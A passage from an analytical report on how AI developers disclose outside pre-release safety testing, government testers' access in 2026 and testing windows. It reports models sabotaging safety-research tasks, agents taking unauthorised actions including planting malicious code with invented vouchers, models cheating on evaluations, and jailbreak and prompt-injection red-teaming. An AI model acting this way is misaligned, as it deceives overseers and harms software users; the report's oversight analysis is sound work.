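Meta moved furthest towards openness. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Llama 4, but a year later Meta listed eight organisations for Muse Spark, more than OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5. Some of the eight may only have given advice, so the longer list is not enough to rank Meta above OpenAI.

### What Simula found in the cards

Other researchers have compared the cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises mid-2026 work by CAISS, a Norwegian research centre whose acronym is easy to confuse with that of CAISI, the American government tester. The researchers compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic, and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open the documents were and how far outsiders could verify them, but did not test any models.

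They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because some depend on the company's internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings it doesn't offer to the public. Similar practices are common across the industry, and Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into its training data. This makes outside testers more important, since a tester with special access may be able to check results that other outsiders can't.

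The summary includes a good example of how a developer can play down a named tester's result, though it does not rank the companies on how they name testers. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula explains this as the model working against attempts to test its own behaviour. Anthropic published the finding and credited UK AISI, but the researchers objected that the card reports such setbacks "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They called this the clearest sign of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence shows, and saw comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5.

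A reader who finds a tester's name should therefore read the whole passage and compare it with the card's summary. In this card, the summary's reassuring sentence about METR refers to automated AI research, so it doesn't offset UK AISI's findings about sabotage.

### When no name appears

Outsiders may have tested a model even if no evaluator is named. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro described testing by civil society and commercial organisations without naming any of them. For Grok 4, the Future of Life Institute cites only xAI's survey answer as evidence of outside testing, so without the survey it might have recorded none. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't answer the 2026 survey, and outsiders may have tested their models without public mention.

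If a developer mentions no outside tests in its card, launch post or survey answers, that is weak evidence that there were none, because developers like to publicise favourable ones. The evidence is even weaker for a company that publishes little about safety in general.

An outside test does not by itself show that the developer cooperated before release. Anyone can test a model once it is public, and if it can be downloaded, they don't need an account with the developer. The Future of Life Institute reports scores on a Stanford safety benchmark for models from all three companies that didn't mention outside testing. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.80 out of 1, and Mistral's model scored 0.67. These scores are evidence about how the models behave, but they don't show that either company gave anyone early access. A government institute's study of a released model doesn't show early access either,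 unless the institute states that it had the model before release.

The surest way to tell whether a tester had early access is to compare the test dates with the release date. For OpenAI's models, a tester that mentions the company's review probably had early access, because OpenAI's right to approve what testers publish covers only results from before release.

### Reasons for leaving a name out

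A developer may have good reasons for keeping a tester anonymous. The tester may have asked for anonymity, perhaps because it doesn't want the public to read its work as an endorsement. An organisation that holds test questions about nuclear weapons might not want that known, for security reasons. A contract may also forbid the developer to name the tester. Brundage and colleagues write that evaluations typically take place under custom, confidential contracts, and that outsiders usually can't tell whether Google's unnamed assessors are free to discuss their work.

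They accept that some information is too dangerous to publish but argue that this leaves many of the gaps in reporting unexplained. Several of them work for METR or Apollo, which benefit when developers credit them, but Google's documents support the argument. The company had already named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode in a launch post, so it could hardly have needed to keep their involvement secret in the safety report. It may have had reason to conceal which of them ran a particular test, though that seems more plausible for nuclear risks than for deception.

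The main problem with anonymity is that nobody can ask the tester to confirm the developer's account. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind wrote that the outside groups chose their own methods and that their findings were consistent with its internal results in several areas. Both statements may well be true, but readers have to take Google's word for them. Naming the tester helps even if no reader contacts them, because the developer knows the tester could publicly object to a misleading summary. Brundage and colleagues add that anonymity makes it harder for other companies to find and hire the same evaluators.

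A developer that can't name a tester could still explain why, describe what kind of organisation the tester is, and state whether the tester checked the published summary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it shows evaluators its planned summaries before release so they can confirm the facts. A developer could do the same with an anonymous tester.

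## Government testers' access in 2026 and how developers reported it

In 2026, CAISI, the American government's tester, stopped publishing in the same months that it signed agreements with more companies. Readers therefore couldn't check developers' accounts of its testing, even when the developers named it. UK AISI kept publishing but did not get early access to one of the year's most capable models. The public learned most of this from journalists rather than from system cards.

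### Agreements with five developers

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It already had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called these "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. CAISI had renegotiated them to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI Action Plan.

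The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site that summarised the announcement. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so CAISI could measure dangerous abilities without having to get past refusals.

An agreement doesn't show that CAISI tested any particular model. OpenAI named CAISI as a tester of GPT-5, but the testers Google named for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not include a government body. If a card from one of the five companies doesn't mention CAISI, the safest entry is "not stated", because CAISI may have tested the model anyway.

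In May, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three new agreements without explaining why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On June 9 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* noted. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, also relayed another outlet's reporting, so fewer journalists had confirmed the story than had written about it.

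On June 26, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about the reports. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) cites the Journal's article, so it isn't independent confirmation either. But by November, the Associated Press story carried by ABC News stated as fact that the office had stopped publishing its research. The White House did not answer the reporter's specific questions about the office.

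Budd's letter gives some idea of what the public lost by citing two CAISI reports, from September 2025 and May 2026, on models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Budd valued this work because it warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise have used. Anyone can download those models, so other researchers can repeat some of the tests. They can't do that for an unreleased American model, so a government report on one would be hardest to replace. The joint British and American reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024 included success rates, descriptions of faults in the version tested and a warning not to treat the results as a sign of safety. A developer could leave all of that out of its own summary of the same tests.

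CAISI also became less independent of the White House. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reported that the removal was attributed partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the office prominence and money. While the office's reports remain unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered them.

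### A testing framework that the public can't read

Executive Order 14409, which led to the pause, is dated June 2. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides when officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Budd's summary of the order doesn't mention a role for CAISI, and he asked the administration to let CAISI and the NSA work together.

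A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before the model first goes to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early. This maximum is slightly longer than the EU code's example of 20 business days, but the government might take only a week. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which could be well before the public does.

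On August 4, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, according to a White House official, the government had finished the testing framework by its deadline. The tests are voluntary and cover only hacking. On September 10 CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had nevertheless declined to produce key documents.

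If a developer wrote in a system card that it had "completed testing under the US government's voluntary framework", readers would know that the tests concerned hacking and that the government could have asked for up to 30 days. They couldn't look up which tests the government ran or what counted as a worrying result. They also couldn't take the statement as reassurance about biological weapons or loss of control, which the framework doesn't cover.

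### Mythos 5.1 and the missing British test

On September 1 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking. Claude Mythos 5.1 is available only to vetted users and has some of those safeguards relaxed.

The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before release, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The article seems to confuse Mythos 5 with the earlier Mythos Preview when it dates Mythos 5 to April, but its contrast between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 holds because Anthropic's card for Mythos 5 included UK AISI's findings, as Simula noted.

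Officials confirmed the story only gradually. The Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week". The question concerned only one of these companies, and the reply praised cooperation with the other. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, was more direct and acknowledged the lack of access.

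Anthropic did not reply to ITPro's questions. Its launch announcement came closest to an explanation, describing the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and saying the company was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. OpenAI's decision to share Astra is evidence that any such shift did not extend to all of them.

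The limit to American organisations doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that UK AISI tested Mythos 5 even though that model had also been restricted to selected American organisations. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because at least part of UK AISI's testing probably took place before the restrictions. Anthropic already had some of UK AISI's findings when it published the Mythos 5 card, and the restrictions seem to have come after the model's launch.

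Security may also have played a part. Weeks before the launch, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. UK AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards against hacking for these tests. Anthropic afterwards paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its controls. The company might understandably hesitate to allow another such test, but nobody involved has given this as the reason.

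### What Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card

In a passage about prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names UK AISI and CAISI as partners of Gray Swan in creating a benchmark. Gray Swan ran that benchmark on the new model. The sentence naming the two government bodies does not describe either of them testing the model, but a reader who searched only for names could easily record two government tests.

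Anthropic names no outside testers in the card's "External testing" section. It writes that it ran most evaluations itself, that outsiders tested different versions of the model, and that their input contributed to its decisions on risk and release. It refers readers to later sections for each tester's contribution. METR appears in the section on automating AI research. In the chapter on hacking, Anthropic credits Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan with attacks on Fable 5.1's safeguards.

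These attacks show only how hard it is to misuse the public version. Anthropic used its own test runs to measure how well the model can hack with the safeguards off, and it concludes that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest overall hacking ability of any model it has released. An outside check would have been especially useful here, but UK AISI, Anthropic's usual government tester, was absent this time after testing Claude Opus 4.7 for hacking.

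Anthropic doesn't mention this gap in the card's summary, the section on external testing or the chapter on hacking. The summary also describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to "vetted individuals and organizations" but omits the American restriction, which the launch announcement included. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to say that a particular tester was missing, since the law covers only evaluators who were involved. But a developer can easily disclose such an absence, as OpenAI did with METR and GPT-5.5.

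The card contains a good argument for outside testing. Anthropic writes that external evaluators caught several recent incidents that its internal alignment evaluations had missed, including the file access that an unnamed partner observed in the new model.

UK AISI could still test Fable 5.1 after release, as anyone could, but this would be a poor substitute. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request about hacking, the request usually goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, so testing it would reveal little about Mythos 5.1. The findings would also come too late to change the safeguards before launch. Ticong notes that Anthropic had previously given government researchers its systems at several stages of development and changed its defences because of their findings.

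### The American request and its reversal

On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on September 25, so it is better established than the June story was at first.

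A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The policy is consistent with UK AISI's test of Astra because the US government asked only to go first. If American officials finished with Astra quickly, OpenAI could have given it to UK AISI next and still released it on time. However, a request to wait can amount to a refusal if the American review lasts until launch day.

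The White House's request may not explain what happened with Mythos 5.1. Stan relays Politico's view that Anthropic "appears" to have complied so far, with Mythos 5.1 as the example. But Anthropic declined to comment, and the reports don't show that the request was made before September 1. Anthropic may have acted on the request, anticipated it or decided for its own reasons.

The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give UK AISI early access to their models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), so the reversal rested on one newspaper's account. Even if the Telegraph was right, companies may share their models but don't have to, because British testing remains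 voluntary.

The episode makes it harder for readers of system cards to interpret a missing name. UK AISI's absence from a card published in September 2026 may reflect the developer's choice or a request from its government. Readers would need to know which before blaming the company for avoiding scrutiny.

### When the developer's summary is the only account

Naming a tester puts less pressure on a developer to be accurate when the tester is CAISI and the administration has told it not to publish. The developer could still break the law by inventing a result, since SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it runs much less legal risk by quoting only the reassuring part of a mixed result.

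If a developer writes, "CAISI tested our model before release, and its findings were consistent with ours," that is good evidence that CAISI had some access. Readers learn little from it about the findings, because two tests can be consistent without being equally thorough. And if the developer found that its model could complete most of a cyberattack, agreement from CAISI would be a reason for concern.

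| What the developer discloses | What a reader can infer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A favourable government finding | The tester had access, and at least one result suited the developer | Whether other results were worse |
| An unfavourable government finding | The finding is probably real, since the developer had no reason to invent it | How serious the full result was |
| The tester's name without a result | The tester probably had some access | Whether the result was good, bad, classified or never finished |
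| Nothing about government testing | Very little | Whether a test took place |

The unfavourable findings deserve the most trust. Anthropic's publication of UK AISI's results on sabotage by Mythos 5 is more convincing than praise from a government tester would have been, though researchers criticised the company for presenting the results so quietly.

The NSA director controls who sees the assessments from the classified tests, so a developer may not know how its own model scored, or may know and be unable to tell anyone. If a card leaves out the result of a government hacking test, the omission is therefore poor evidence that the company is hiding a bad score.

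In June the United States temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over the risk of a jailbreak. ITPro reports that Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access to end the dispute. The public could tell from the restriction that officials had found something they disliked, without seeing any test report. People can infer less when a government lets a release go ahead, because the government may have found nothing serious or may have skipped the test.

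### The security case for secrecy

Governments have good reasons to keep some results private. A hostile state could use a detailed report on a model's hacking ability to decide which model is worth stealing and what to use it for. Budd, who wanted CAISI to publish more, agreed that theft by adversaries was a real danger and worried about foreign attempts to corrupt American AI systems. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, it also makes sense to fix the most important systems before more people get access to the model.

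This last argument supports a short American head start better than keeping a model from UK AISI altogether. The institute is a government body in an allied country, and British hospitals and banks may run the same vulnerable software as American ones. The Cabinet Office made a similar point when it told ITPro that these risks "do not stop at national borders".

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. Outsiders can spot the conflicting o1 scores from the 2024 joint test only because NIST's summary and the full report are both public. Under the executive order, the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has the expertise and position to correct an error.

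The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the classified standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra step would take time and resources, but the federation considers this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Assessors with security clearances would probably make the government's decisions more reliable, but people reading a system card still couldn't see the results.

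Partial publication would help that reader more. In 2024 UK AISI withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but published the rest, and Budd asked only that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". Even if CAISI kept every result secret, it could confirm which versions of which models it had tested and the dates of testing. It would have to confirm every model it tests, because confirming only the covered frontier models would reveal which ones had crossed the classified threshold for hacking.

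## Working out how long the testers had

Few developers publish the dates of a test, although they could do so without revealing anything about its contents. The figures they do publish measure different things. For example, OpenAI wrote that METR's work on GPT-5 "spanned 3 weeks", which could mean that METR had the model for three weeks or that its staff were busy for three weeks of a longer period. METR received the model four weeks before release, not three, according to miclchen's compilation, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did most of the research for the compilation and a person spot-checked it, so it is best used as a guide to the original documents.

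### Four measures of time

Developers and evaluators use at least four measures, often without saying which:

- Time from first access to release starts when the tester receives any version of the model and ends when the developer releases it.
- Days of access, or the testing window, are the days on which the tester could use the model before release.
- Days of active testing are the days on which the tester ran tests or studied the results.
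- Hours of labour are the hours that all the tester's staff spent on the work, added together.

The time from first access to release is usually the easiest to work out, because release dates are public. It also makes the developer look best, because it includes any days after the tester handed in its results. Counting only the days of access requires knowing when access ended. If nobody gives that date, the time to release is an upper limit on the days of access.

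Active testing can be much shorter than the access period. miclchen quotes a description of CAISI's test of Claude Opus 4.5 as "a one-week window" that included at least two to three days of red-teaming. Someone who recorded only "one week" might assume there was twice as much red-teaming as there was. The date the tester sent preliminary results to the developer is often the best clue to when active testing ended.

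Some test periods continue after release, and only the testing done before release could have affected the launch. OpenAI's red-teamers worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, but the company launched the model on May 13, so about two and a half of the nearly four months of testing came before the launch.

Hours of labour can't be worked out from dates. OpenAI says FAR.AI spent 80 hours over one week attacking GPT-5's safeguards, about what two people could do working full time. The GPT-4 experts whom the Financial Times interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours over several months. FAR.AI worked over a much shorter period but put in at least twice as many hours as any one of them.

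A large total of hours doesn't show that anyone studied the model for long. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming on GPT-5, but this was spread across over 400 outside testers and experts, an average of roughly 12 hours each. Hours also understate automated testing, because a program can run unattended. Microsoft's red team, for example, used software to hold almost a million adversarial conversations with GPT-5.

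### From calendar days to business days

The EU code gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable testing period, so comparing a test with it usually means converting dates into business days. The counts below cover weekdays from the first day of access through the last day of testing, minus public holidays in the tester's country. They leave out release day, since a test finished that day would be too late to change much.

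Twenty business days take at least 26 calendar days, even if the period starts on a Monday and includes no holidays. A window given in a card as "three weeks" is therefore shorter than the code's example, whatever the dates.

Holidays matter most in short tests. METR received OpenAI's o1-mini on Wednesday, August 28, 2024, and finished on Monday, September 9, according to miclchen. One of the nine weekdays in that period was Labor Day, so METR had eight business days. It received the larger o1-preview only on September 3, which left five business days with that model.

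The number of working days can also depend on the tester's country. SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026, a period with six weekdays. A British tester with the same dates would have had four working days, because of the Good Friday and Easter Monday holidays.

Converting the testing windows to business days puts them on the same scale, but it doesn't measure how much anyone worked. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday, and its staff may well have started that weekend.

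### Windows that developers and testers have disclosed

The table covers tests that developers or evaluators reported between February 2025 and June 2026. Entries credited only to miclchen rely on that compilation's quotations and should be checked against the original card or report before anyone repeats them. Two entries have no dates. In the general section on external testing in its Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic wrote that outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model, but it did not name them or give dates there. METR (2026) listed the versions and information it received for its test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long it had them.

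| Model and tester | Stated time | Weekdays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, METR | 7 days of access to one checkpoint | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR | Most of the work done in one week | 5 | miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, METR | "15 days" or "three weeks" of work | 10 to 15 | OpenAI; miclchen |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unnamed testers | Longest continuous access: over 3 weeks, up to 5 | 15 to 25 | Future of Life Institute |
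| Grok 4, unnamed testers | Longest continuous access: over 5 weeks | 25 or more | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5, METR | First access July 10, preliminary results August 1, release August 7 | 17 to results, 20 to release | miclchen |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | 80 hours over 1 week | 5 | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | Access September 22, release September 29 | 5 to release | Future of Life Institute; miclchen |
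| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR | First access November 4, preliminary report November 14 | 9 to report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, UK AISI | 8 days of testing from November 13 | 6 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, CAISI | One-week window | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, CAISI | One-week window | 5 | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, unnamed groups | No dates in the general section | Not stated | Anthropic |
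| GPT-5.5, SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | No dates | Not stated | METR |

Some of these conversions required a judgement. UK AISI's eight days with Opus 4.5 were much more likely to be calendar days, which include six weekdays, than working days. Eight working days from Thursday, November 13 would have ended on November 24, the day Anthropic released the model.

The evidence is weakest for the longest access windows in the table. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that an outside evaluator had continuous access to Grok 4 for more than five weeks, but it didn't name its testers, so readers can't ask them to confirm this. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) states that no frontier company appeared to have given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. If xAI's answer is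 accurate, that statement is wrong. Charnock and colleagues may have missed the answer or decided that it had too little support to count.

Anthropic first made an early version of Mythos Preview available for internal use on February 24, 2026, and published the card on April 7. If outside testers got the model no earlier than the company's own staff did, they had at most six weeks, or 30 weekdays, and possibly far less.

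The February date also matters because some risks, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research, begin when staff start using the model. A tester could have a model for a month before release and still start too late to prevent such harm. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside safety tests of GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment, while xAI said that outside safety tests of Grok 4 finished before that stage.

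### Fifteen days or three weeks for o3

OpenAI wrote in its card for o3 and o4-mini that METR's work "spanned 15 days". According to miclchen, METR's own report gave the period as "only three weeks", which seems to be six days longer.

METR's three weeks and OpenAI's 15 days agree if OpenAI meant working days, since three weeks contain exactly 15. But "spanned" more naturally describes calendar days, and 15 calendar days contain only 10 or 11 weekdays. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR may have included time that OpenAI left out, such as preparing its tests beforehand or writing up the results.

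The documents don't show which explanation is right, so a careful record would give both figures and their sources. Both are under 20 business days. OpenAI's figure is the shorter one, so the discrepancy doesn't suggest that the company exaggerated.

### GPT-5 by each measure

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on Thursday, July 10, 2025. It shared preliminary results on Friday, August 1, and OpenAI released the model on Thursday, August 7. No American federal holiday fell in this period.

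METR got access with two weekdays left in the week. The next three weeks added 15, for a total of 17 weekdays through August 1. Monday to Wednesday of the following week bring the total to 20, or 21 counting release day.

| What the reader counts | Calendar days | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| METR's "three weeks" of evaluation | 21 | 15 |
| First access to preliminary results | 23 | 17 |
| First access to the day before release | 28 | 20 |
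| First access to release day, inclusive | 29 | 21 |

OpenAI could therefore count 20 business days between first access and release, while a critic could count 15 or 17 days of work. The code's example includes preparation and analysis but not idle days before release, so 17 is the better starting point. That figure may be slightly too low, because METR probably kept analysing results and revising its report after August 1. It is unclear whether METR could still use the model in that final week.

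OpenAI's survey answer leaves the length of METR's access unclear. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 was more than two weeks and at most three. That matches the length of the evaluation METR described, but METR's access would have lasted four weeks if it had continued until release. OpenAI may have ended METR's access before release, restarted the count when a new checkpoint arrived, or reported the length of the evaluation instead of the length of access.

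These figures don't show how many hours METR's staff worked, and they don't apply to the other testers. OpenAI labels SecureBio's results with the version SecureBio tested, and the helpful-only version is labeled July 26. If OpenAI made that version on that date, SecureBio had it for at most 12 days before release, including eight weekdays. Two outside groups had two weeks to look for prompt injections, and 19 biologists had ten days to look for jailbreaks.

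### A one-week test of Claude Sonnet 4.5

UK AISI got access to an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday, September 22, 2025. Anthropic released the model seven days later, on Monday, September 29. That period included five weekdays before release day.

UK AISI must have had less time than that to test if its findings were to appear in the card. According to the Future of Life Institute, the outside testers sent Anthropic summaries of their initial findings, which the company tried to reproduce and compared with its own. The date UK AISI sent its summary isn't public, but if it was Thursday evening, UK AISI would have had four weekdays to test, and Anthropic would have had one weekday and a weekend to check the findings.

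Charnock and colleagues describe the access to this model as "less than a week" in one place and "only 1 week" in another. Both can be right if the test took less than a week within a seven-day window. miclchen quotes Anthropic as acknowledging "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround".

UK AISI changed key features of its test environments to see whether the changes affected the model's behaviour, rather than only running a standard set of questions once. This helps to show whether a model behaved well because of its values or because something in the scenario revealed that it was being tested. A week was enough for some of these checks, though a longer test could have covered more.

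### What testers can't do in a short window

When time is short, testers lose the chance to recover from a fault. METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how quickly two weeks can pass. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the later checkpoint as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations.

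METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on Friday, November 14. Except where it clearly refers to an early checkpoint, the published report contains only results collected after the warning. METR therefore had at most three weekdays to collect the draft's results on the final version, although it describes the evaluation as taking two weeks. It may have added more results before publishing on November 19. If OpenAI had found the bug on the 14th, METR might have had to choose between delaying its report and relying on results it no longer trusted.

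Testers may also have to wait for the developer to answer their questions. On November 5, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions, including whether training had encouraged the model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most critical ones on November 10, three working days later. METR could run tests in the meantime, but it had less time left to follow up on the answers.

Testers also need time to check results by hand. METR used an AI monitor to look for cheating in 385 of the model's task attempts. The monitor flagged 27, and staff read those and decided that 14 were cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered METR's main estimate, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

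Good elicitation also requires experiments. METR wanted to know whether the model would do better with Codex, OpenAI's own software for coding agents. Early results suggested that it would do worse, but METR couldn't complete an exact comparison during the assessment. METR said that problems with its infrastructure prevented it from using the same tasks. A longer window might have allowed it to fix them.

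Building a new test usually takes longer than repeating an old one. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun failed tests, and often find only obvious vulnerabilities. METR was an exception, since it did rerun its tests on Codex-Max. But Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

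METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show why evaluators may need new tests at short notice. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of how long a task it could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the cheating. Discarding those attempts left no data for several long tasks. METR still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but relied partly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Tasks that were harder to cheat on might have given a firmer answer. Without dates, readers can't tell whether METR had time to build them.

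Rare problems take many hours to find. The 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 worked for about 380 hours in total and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information of practical use for developing a biological weapon, and said its monitoring would have blocked all three. At that rate of about one useful jailbreak per 127 hours, a team that worked for 80 hours would have had a roughly even chance of finding none.

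TechBriefly (2025) reported that testers of an older model, GPT-4, had six months and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two. The claim comes from unnamed people, and testers have better tools now, so it doesn't follow that every model needs two months of testing. But none of the named testers in the table had that long.

### When a short window is less of a problem

A developer could reply that the tester already knew its systems, which is a fair point about UK AISI and GPT-5. As part of a longer collaboration, OpenAI gave the institute prototype safeguards and details of how its monitoring worked, which made it easier to find weaknesses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received updated answers to an earlier questionnaire and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, which probably saved time. A week could therefore be reasonable for UK AISI but far too short for an organisation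 testing its first OpenAI model.

Early checkpoints help in a similar way. METR used one from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to look for broken tasks in its test suite, which it could do before the final version was ready. It also had the early checkpoint attempt two very long programming projects three times each, and had the final version attempt them twice each. Every attempt failed. The early attempts made the result more convincing, though they could not have revealed an ability that the model gained later.

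Ready-made tests are the best argument for a short testing window. SecureBio has benchmarks that it can run on each new model, and it ran each of its evaluations of GPT-5 ten times. A week may be plenty if the only question is whether a model knows more virology than the previous one. The argument fails when a model can do something new, because a test written for older models may not measure it.

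Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up staff time and may delay developers' releases. They also point out that a model can change a great deal in 20 business days, so a tester who starts early may study a model quite different from the one the public gets. The obvious compromise is to start early and reserve a fixed number of days for the final version. The Codex-Max test came close to this arrangement, but the bug used up most of the reserved time.

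Better access can make up for some of the limits of a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers needs fewer samples to get a reliable result. But extra documents are less useful in a very short test because the testers don't have time to read them.

### How often developers leave the time out

Nobody can count every card that omits the length of testing, because no complete list of outside tests exists. miclchen found some timing information for 13 releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The compilation leaves out models without any, so readers can't use it to work out what share of developers' cards include timing information.

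The Future of Life Institute recorded a length of access for three of the eight models in its winter 2025 edition. For a fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recorded only a start date. It recorded neither for the other four, and it found no mention of outside testing for three of those.

Even a detailed card can leave out how long most testers had. OpenAI named nine outside testers of GPT-5 but gave a definite duration for only two, METR and FAR.AI. It wrote that Microsoft spent "several weeks" and gave no duration for Apollo, SecureBio, Pattern Labs, Gray Swan, CAISI or UK AISI. In the o3 card, OpenAI gave a duration for METR but not for the four other organisations it named as having early access.

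The disclosed testing windows may not be typical. Many of them are METR's, partly because METR often publishes how long it had. METR may also get better treatment than less prominent testers. TechBriefly reported that eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, had "just days" to evaluate new models. One of the people it quoted was testing o3, which METR had for at least 15 days. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, also told Transformer, in *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models, so METR's best-documented test was better than its usual ones.

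The reported testing times could also be biased in the other direction, toward short ones. An evaluator that had only three days has a good reason to say so, because this explains why its findings are limited, while one that had two months might not think the length worth mentioning. Government institutes may have run long tests whose length nobody reported, so a missing figure isn't evidence that a test was short.

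## Establishing which version was tested and with what access

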